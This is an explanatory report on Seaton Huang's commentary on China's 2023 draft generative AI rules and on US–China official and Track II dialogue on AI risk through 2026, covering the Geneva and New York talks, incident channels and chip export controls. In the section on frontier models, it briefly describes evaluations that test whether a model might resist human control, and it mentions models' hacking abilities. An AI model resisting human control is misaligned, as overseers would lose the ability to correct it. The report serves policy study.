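# Seaton Huang and the prospects for US–China dialogue on AI risk

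## Who Seaton Huang is and what he argues

Seaton Huang analyses technology policy in China and the United States. In April 2023 he was a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His author page at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, places him in the Council's Asia program and its digital and cyberspace program. His Stanford University staff profile, *Seaton Huang*, lists him as a geopolitical risk analyst at the Hoover Institution, the university's policy research centre. The profile gives no start date for that post, but it includes memberships that began in 2024, so the profile dates from that year or later. He earned a bachelor's degree at Northeastern University in 2019 and a master's at Columbia in 2020, and he studied and worked in China as a Fulbright-Hays scholar.

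Searches for Huang's name turned up no assessment of US–China dialogue on AI risk. They did turn up a translation and a short commentary from April 2023 about how China regulates AI at home. This work is still relevant to the talks, because two governments can agree that AI is risky while having different risks in mind.

### What the two governments are talking about

The case for US–China dialogue rests on the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that a model can do catastrophic damage anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two governments first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their Woodside summit the previous November to hold talks. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, two years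 then passed without direct government engagement on AI safety before Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue.

Such meetings between representatives of the two governments are official, or Track I, talks. Unofficial, or Track II, talks bring together scholars, former officials and company experts who do not speak for their governments. When serving officials also attend, the talks are called Track 1.5. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical Track II meeting, held over four days in Beijing in October 2025, at which former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record. (Huang has been a member of the National Committee since 2024, but this is not evidence that he took part.) The format is attractive because participants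 can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the think tank's long-running exchange with Tsinghua University, adds that unofficial groups can take up a question before governments have fully worked out their positions.

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment gave two American examples, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws in software that experts had missed for decades. People can use that ability to repair software or to break into a bank. Risk evaluation means testing models for such dangers. Evaluators give a model dangerous tasks, such as helping with a cyberattack, and see how far it gets, or they put it in situations where it might resist human control and watch what it does.

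US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. They are relevant to AI risk because developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models. They are also a grievance for China. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that at Geneva the American side complained of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese side of American "restrictions and pressure".

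### The draft rules of April 2023

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. ChatGPT had caused a sensation a few months earlier, and Chinese companies were hurrying to offer their own versions. The draft had 21 articles, and the public had until 10 May to comment. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

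Article 6 sounds most like AI safety. Before offering a generative AI product to the public, a company had to submit a security assessment to the regulator and file details of its algorithms. Many people in the West would like frontier developers to face a test before launch too, but this assessment was to follow existing provisions for internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The regulator was worried about services that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Huang and colleagues translate *anquan pinggu* as "security assessment", but *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and an English speaker who heard "safety assessment" in talks might picture a quite different test.

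Article 4 required output to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and banned, among much else, subversion of state power, incitement of separatism, false information, and anything that might upset the economic or social order. Output also had to be "true and accurate", which is hard to ensure with a language model because it learns patterns in text and has no separate store of facts to check them against. Article 5 made the provider responsible for the output as if it had produced the content itself, even if it only supplied the model for other firms to build on. If the model produced a forbidden answer, Article 15 gave the company three months to prevent a repeat by retraining the model or using similar methods.

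Some of the draft would look familiar in Brussels or Washington, such as its provisions against discrimination and those on consent for the use of personal data, copyright in training data and the labelling of generated images. The draft followed two other Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, was about right when he wrote in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that information control was a central goal of all three, but that they also covered much else.

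The draft's omissions matter more for the later talks. It did not require companies to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, or might act against their operators' instructions. The closest provision was Article 19, which required providers to cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics, and which listed writing malicious software alongside spam and online hype. The draft therefore treated malware as customer misconduct to be dealt with after the fact. In the spring of 2023, hardly anyone was legislating for dangerous abilities in the models themselves, and the models of the time gave lawmakers less reason to.

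### Huang's reading of the draft

Huang also commented on the rules he had helped to translate. DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, published the same month, includes a short entry in which he asks whether Chinese firms could meet the state's demands and still sell products people wanted.

He first argues that the censorship provisions continued China's existing policy on online content, and he calls "Socialist Core Values" a "nebulous term" that had for years stood for the general decorum expected of Chinese citizens. He focuses on the burden of compliance, since firms would be legally responsible for both their training data and their output. He sees two likely ways for them to cope. They could train on information that had already passed through China's internet filters, or they could use reinforcement learning from human feedback,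 in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it away from the ones they reject. Either would take more staff or specialised software, and he thinks the job would be hard because such systems everywhere had already readily produced deepfakes and disinformation.

In his entry, Huang treats the security assessment as one more expense, since it would require extra due diligence before release. He notes that some Chinese firms, including the cybersecurity company QiAnXin, were already exploring services to help providers through it. He does not discuss whether the assessment would make a model less dangerous, which is reasonable, since the draft did not address that question either. He thought the regulators' concerns about intellectual property were by no means unique to China, but that it remained unclear how a firm could gather training data without infringing someone's rights.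 He concludes that these legal and financial hurdles made it unclear whether generative AI in China would reach the productivity, profits and consumer excitement seen in other markets.

Others in the DigiChina forum shared the doubt, but for different reasons. Helen Toner, one of Huang's fellow translators, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected Chinese groups to struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors, because Article 7 would have required companies to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, thought the censors had the harder problem. They relied on keywords, which are little use against a program that composes a new answer to every question, so the state had to push companies to build political limits into the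 models themselves. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, another of the translators, agreed with Huang that the rules were unsurprising but was less gloomy about business. He expected Chinese services to focus on narrower tasks in cars, household goods and public services, with ample government support.

The commercial doubt now looks mistaken. The final rules, issued in July 2023, still required providers to adhere to core socialist values, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, which also describes Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and adapt) spreading abroad. By May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 before long. Censorship evidently did not stop Chinese developers from competing. Huang had left the question open and was writing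 about a draft, so this is hardly a failed prediction. But the developers' progress does mean that Chinese models now belong in any discussion of frontier risk, which was far from obvious when he wrote.

The filing system in China's 2023 rules may prove more useful to the talks than the rules' content standards. Through it, developers conduct security assessments and disclose how they trained their algorithms. In the DigiChina forum, Sheehan argued that the regulator had been able to produce the draft quickly because it reused tools from earlier regulations, above all the filing system, which he called a flexible tool that regulators could embed in each new regulation. If so, a government that already receives a filing before launch could presumably ask for the results of a cyberattack test in it. But the Cyberspace Administration may not be able to judge those results. Triolo doubted that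 an agency built to police content had the technical knowledge even for the job it had set itself in 2023.

The Chinese idea of AI risk appears to have widened since then. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute discusses China's reaction to Mythos, which its American developer Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Lee writes that officials in Beijing first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave China "a real incentive" to support an agreement on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

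## The official talks and the unofficial exchanges

The two governments have held few meetings on AI risk, all of them short and all after Huang's 2023 comments. Scholars and former officials from the two countries started meeting earlier, and their talks have had fewer interruptions.

### How an official round works

Official talks on AI have so far started with the two presidents. After Biden and Xi made their commitment at Woodside, officials had to settle who would go and what they would discuss. Delegates present positions their ministries have cleared in advance, so an official who likes the other side's proposal has to take it home for approval before accepting it. Afterwards, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. A joint statement is harder to produce because both governments must approve every word, and it is a political promise that no court will enforce.

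The two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the Woodside summit. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had agreed in Bangkok that January to hold them in the spring. American officials told reporters beforehand that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out any bargain over chips. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the participants as mid-level officials from whom neither government expected a tangible result.

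Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, lists the participants in the official talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. The science ministry, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which wrote the 2023 draft rules, took part in support.

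The Americans had sent technology specialists to meet a Chinese team led by specialists on the United States. Geopolitechs notes that the agency leading the Chinese team does not usually negotiate on technical AI governance, and reads the choice as a sign of what China wanted from the meeting. China treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as an area where the two countries could be seen to cooperate while the rest of the relationship was tense. The United States wanted a narrower channel for managing misuse and security risks. The criticism that the delegations were mismatched is only partly fair. The Chinese agencies that regulate AI did attend, so someone on that side could presumably have answered a technical question. But they did not lead the delegation, and the head of a delegation decides how much time goes to testing models and how much to the state of the relationship.

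The American readout called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese one called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans gave no details of the "misuse" they complained of, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Besides this complaint and China's grievance over chips, the two sides disagreed about who should write the rules for everyone else. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role and standards to be based on broad consensus, while the Americans would not endorse a UN-centred approach and seemed wary even of the words "rules" and "standards".

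The meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project. RSIS still thought it worthwhile because it set a precedent. That was a reasonable view at the time, but the precedent is only valuable if more talks follow.

### Why no second round followed

In August 2024, when Sullivan visited Beijing, the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they never fixed a date. The American election was ten weeks away, and neither side had much reason to prepare detailed talks when the Biden administration was about to leave office. At their last meeting, in Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks for that statement. This may be too generous, since the leaders made the statement six months after the talks, which had settled nothing themselves.

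RSIS warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and this is roughly what happened, although nobody announced a suspension. Many people expected Trump to restart some kind of AI safety dialogue after he returned to office, but according to Geopolitechs, Washington stayed lukewarm, and its dealings with China over AI were mostly about chip exports and computing power. The Geneva process also had no secretariat, working groups or scheduled next session, so when the officials who had built it left the White House, nobody in Washington was responsible for calling the next meeting.

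Chinese policy experts kept asking for official talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called directly for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to aisafetychina. These appeals may have helped move the Chinese side toward talks, but Anthropic's Mythos model looks like the better explanation for American interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "step function jump", that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months, and that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

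### Beijing, New York and Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were "a little hard" to propose to a competitor, but a moment later he said "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite. He listed the AI talks among the three most important achievements of the trip and said they could begin within four to eight weeks.

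On 20 September, a few days before Xi was due in Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports Bessent's view of the meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account, which is drier and more informative. The ministry called the meeting the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under that mechanism. The rest of its statement covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

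The ministry meant "first" within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 AI talks separately, whereas in 2026 the two countries' chief economic negotiators added AI to a trade agenda. This fixed the old mismatch, because Bessent and He were counterparts with direct access to their presidents, and neither had to refer every point upwards. It probably also made the talks easier to sustain, because the trade consultations already had staff, a calendar and a reason to continue. But AI risk is now negotiated alongside everything else the two governments are bargaining over, and either side can withhold cooperation on it in a dispute about tariffs. It is also unclear how many people in the New York talks knew how to test a frontier model.

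Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, plus a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American account in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and would next meet by November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight items. It announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange in November 2026, and does not mention any agreement to change the name. The two accounts otherwise match in substance.

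Officials on both sides then described the limits of the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Beijing, a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This was almost the same disagreement as in Geneva. It need not stop the two governments from warning each other about an accident, but it makes them unlikely to agree on shared rules through this channel.

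CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. That seems right. Washington produced a named dialogue and a month for its next session, compared with the general wish to keep talking that came out of Geneva.

### Did the November round take place?

The Chinese side had fairly specific plans for the November dialogue. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with links to Chinese state media, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue?"). It cited a person involved in China's negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries meant to take up concrete problems in November. The account named three: a common way to classify and grade AI risks, starting with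 what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; the scope and procedure for incident reports; and a wider setting for the talks, in which China would take a full part and more countries would have a say.

Bessent's expectations partly overlapped with this list. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, in which he said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not take up the idea of bringing in more countries, which would have been at odds with what Kratsios had written.

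Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The dispute over chips continued despite the meeting, as *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) shows.

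None of these reports mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?") with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next round. Most likely, officials let the date slip, they met quietly, or the governments decided to count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. This evidence does not show that the round was cancelled or that it produced results. By late November, the two governments had published neither an agreed definition of a major risk nor a reporting procedure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

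### How the unofficial exchanges work

In an unofficial dialogue, a think tank or university on each side does most of what governments do in an official one. These hosts pick the participants and agree an agenda. The result is a report, a set of recommendations, or just a conversation that a participant later repeats to a friend in a ministry.

The exchange on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy is the best example because it has lasted so long. It began in October 2019, more than four years before the Geneva talks. The leading figures were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, on the American side and Fu Ying on the Chinese side. The exchange continued through the pandemic, a change of American president, and the long gap in official talks.

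The group has worked on shared terminology, case studies and simulated crises. The September summit shows why shared terminology matters. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, whereas the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Chinese official who reads a promise to discuss the risks of "SI" could reasonably wonder which is meant. Scholars can spend two days on such a question, which is more time than ministers can spare.

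In a case study, each side says where it sees danger in a particular use of AI. In a simulated crisis, participants play officials of the two governments and respond as events unfold. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, warns in aisafetychina's survey of Chinese experts that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. A simulation could usefully test this kind of event, letting participants discover, with nothing at stake, what they would want to know in the first hour and whom they would call.

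It is harder to establish whether the group's ideas have reached governments. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons falls within the group's subject, but the scholars can at most have made that commitment easier for China to accept. The United States had already made it on its own in 2022, and RSIS notes that in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it.

The evidence from 2026 is better. On 12 May, just before Trump landed in Beijing, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed narrow subjects instead, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, Bessent was expecting an exchange on testing, and people on the Chinese side wanted to start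 by defining terms, which left only the exercises without a counterpart. The match is close, and her center had been discussing such questions with Americans for more than six years.

Still, the match does not show that the governments got the ideas from her. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published a similar list two days later, which included incident reporting and evaluation methods, and both lists contain what most specialists would have suggested. According to Stan, the alert system that the governments discussed in New York was an American proposal. It is quite plausible, though, that years of unofficial work had at least made these items familiar in both capitals before anyone needed them.

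Other unofficial contacts developed around the new dialogue in the autumn of 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion that Brookings hosted in early October. 玉渊谭天 interviewed a former OpenAI engineer, a core participant in the unofficial talks, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, and came away more optimistic than a few months earlier. McNerney suggested that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first, building trust and creating institutions for others to copy. Although a state cannot conduct foreign policy, most of the leading American developers are based in California and must follow its laws, so a Chinese regulator could learn something useful from the state government even if the federal government were not interested.

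### Which kind achieves more?

The governments held no formal session on AI risk between May 2024 and September 2026. Supporters of the unofficial talks can point out that during that gap the National Committee's group agreed on a text at its Beijing meeting, which the official delegations in Geneva had not managed to do. Unofficial groups are also more likely to survive elections, and they can examine a subject closely enough to identify the difficulties.

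Unofficial exchanges are also useful for finding out what the other side will refuse. Cai wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance schemes that the United States had defined alone, and that a few technological powers must not turn AI governance into a closed club. Four months later, the Chinese government made the point about a closed club in its own words. An American negotiator who had read her essay would have known not to ask China to adopt a finished American test.

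A strong objection to the unofficial exchanges is that they bind no one. Scholars can easily sign an agreed text because nobody has to carry it out. Only a government can order an official to pick up the phone after an accident, or make a company hand over its test results. Trump and Xi have agreed to create an incident channel, an agreement that six years of good discussion in Track II meetings had been unable to produce. The participants' influence also depends on who is in power. A former official who could reach the Biden White House with one call may get no response from the Trump White House. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which helps their ideas reach officials but makes it harder to tell whether a proposal is a scholar's own or one that a ministry is testing.

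On balance, unofficial talks achieve more than official ones in working out details, but not in securing commitments, and in late 2026 the official channel lacked details. The leaders had agreed to report incidents without publicly defining what counted as one. Scholars could draft a definition in a few weeks, and some probably already have. The definition would then need a place on the agenda of an official meeting, and after November it was unclear when the next one would be.

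## Export controls and mistrust

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng opened the AI dialogue in New York as part of their trade negotiations, and advanced chip sales are among the trade issues that most divide the two countries. The US regards its limits on those sales as a matter of national security, while China regards them as an attempt to hold it back and says so when the two governments discuss AI risk.

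### How chips enter a conversation about safety

Frontier models have both military and commercial uses, so American officials want to limit Chinese developers' access to the chips needed to train them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as an effort to limit China's access to computing power for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". Much of the Chinese reaction is due to the controls' coverage of civilian uses, which means that a Chinese company building a shopping assistant faces the same limits as one working for the army. China's Commerce Ministry complains that the United States has "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

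China raised this grievance in Geneva in 2024. According to its readout, translated by Geopolitechs, it took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". "Pressure" is a mild translation of *daya*, which is closer to "suppression".

American officials had already refused to bargain over chips. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that one of them also told reporters the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration". The Chinese delegation therefore could not win concessions on chips and could only put its objection on the record. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the discussion veered into politics and trade, though they attribute this to the mismatched delegations.

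Trump has been less firm. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day Trump said the issue had not come up, then that it had, and that "something could happen on that". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the inconsistency to Washington's conflicting desires to keep its technological lead and its foreign customers. Trump's remarks also gave Beijing a reason to keep bringing up the controls, because he might change his mind.

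### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls, which required companies to get a licence to sell China chips above a set performance level or much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the export of some models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

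Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration then halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In January 2026 it approved limited sales of the much stronger H200, on the unusual conditions that the US government take a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Around the time of the May summit, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University.

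On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance cannot fully explain the low volume, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing also had doubts. The Fudan researchers write that the chips' stop in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting the terms could look like accepting American authority over the supply chain.

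ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne, Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders" in November and said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

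The newest rule covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import a chip had been able to rent time on one in countries such as Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, which is high enough to exempt small customers. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

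The rule followed a scandal in which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump is right, the wish for good relations with Beijing had already weakened enforcement, even though no one had struck a bargain.

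Many members of Congress want tougher rules, but their main proposals were still not law in mid-November:

- The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule does part of this by regulation.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compare the defence bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the one that had cleared the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.
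- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it by May.
- Another proposal in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips after their sale.

A new Congress sits in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

### Should chips and safety be linked?

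Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead in AI. He told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries "would be having the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States is now. He did not say how much of the lead he credited to export controls, but others have linked the two, as the news site Domino Theory describes. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants tighter controls alongside the talks because he thinks a wide lead would let the United States work out the best rules and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic favors keeping the lead for safety reasons. If Chinese models catch up, it expects companies in both countries to rush out products with less testing and both governments to delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

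Events in 2026 partly support Bessent. Chinese officials grew more interested in an agreement after Mythos demonstrated an ability they lacked. But Mythos also alarmed Washington, and China had already attended talks in Geneva two years earlier. The American lead may also be smaller than Bessent suggests. He called China "substantially behind", but in figures the Fudan researchers quote from Stanford's AI Index, the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March, before Mythos appeared. And a country that is behind may talk without agreeing to limits. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied the AI talks, points out that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating controls while it is behind.

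Paul Triolo fears that tighter controls will endanger the talks. He objects that Anthropic never explains how deeper cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage, and says a strategy that publicly ties Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact.

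Events in November 2026 came close to testing Triolo's fear. The day after BIS released its rule, the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. Xi still met Trump two days later, so contact between the leaders survived a serious new restriction. It is less clear whether the working talks did. If the November session did not take place, the chip rule is one possible reason among several. Triolo's worry is reasonable in any case, since China suspended its military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

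Mallaby's exchange looks harder to arrange. Chinese companies bought few H200s when Washington offered them, and Chinese-made chips already made up more than 41 percent of China's AI chip shipments in 2025. Washington would probably have to offer something much better than an H200, but Congress is moving toward tighter controls.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls separate from safety talks. They want specialists to share methods for testing models and reducing risk without either side making concessions in return, which leaves no reason to bargain over chips. They also think Washington should not use safety talks to limit the abilities of Chinese models, as export controls do. An advantage of their position is that hawks can accept it. McGuire, for example, also wants talks that do not cover export controls, and says even tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on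 safety.

The events of 2026 fit this position best, since the Shenzhen agreement on military AI and the new chip rule came within days of each other. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. But the two subjects are only formally separate. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them, and since September the AI dialogue has also run through an economic channel. BIS (2026) announced that its November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore helped write a chip restriction while he was leading the talks on AI risk, and his Chinese counterparts are unlikely to treat the two as unrelated.

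### Suspicion on both sides

Some Americans fear that China wants the talks mainly for show. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor summarizes the critics' argument that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military and arms control talks and will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The Geneva readout shows that China does make such complaints. According to Kimmel, hawks also argue that long negotiations suit China because they delay changes it dislikes. He adds that either government may want to talk without acting, if only to look responsible.

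Others worry about what Chinese officials might learn. When Semafor asked senators about the planned dialogue in May, their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, saw "the likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". The risk depends on what the delegates bring, and a list of dangers to test for reveals much less than a model's weights. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argues that talks also show the United States where China is going. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, a goal that suspicious Chinese officials would already expect Americans to have.

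The sharpest American accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. The new model acquires some of the stronger one's ability at much lower cost, so distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A White House memorandum in the spring of 2026 alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms by name, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the charge "groundless".

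The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the copying. The two governments would struggle to resolve this by agreement. In 2015 they promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge it. A promise not to distil models would have the same problem, since each question put to a model can look like an ordinary customer's. Bessent and He still met in New York twelve days after the accusation.

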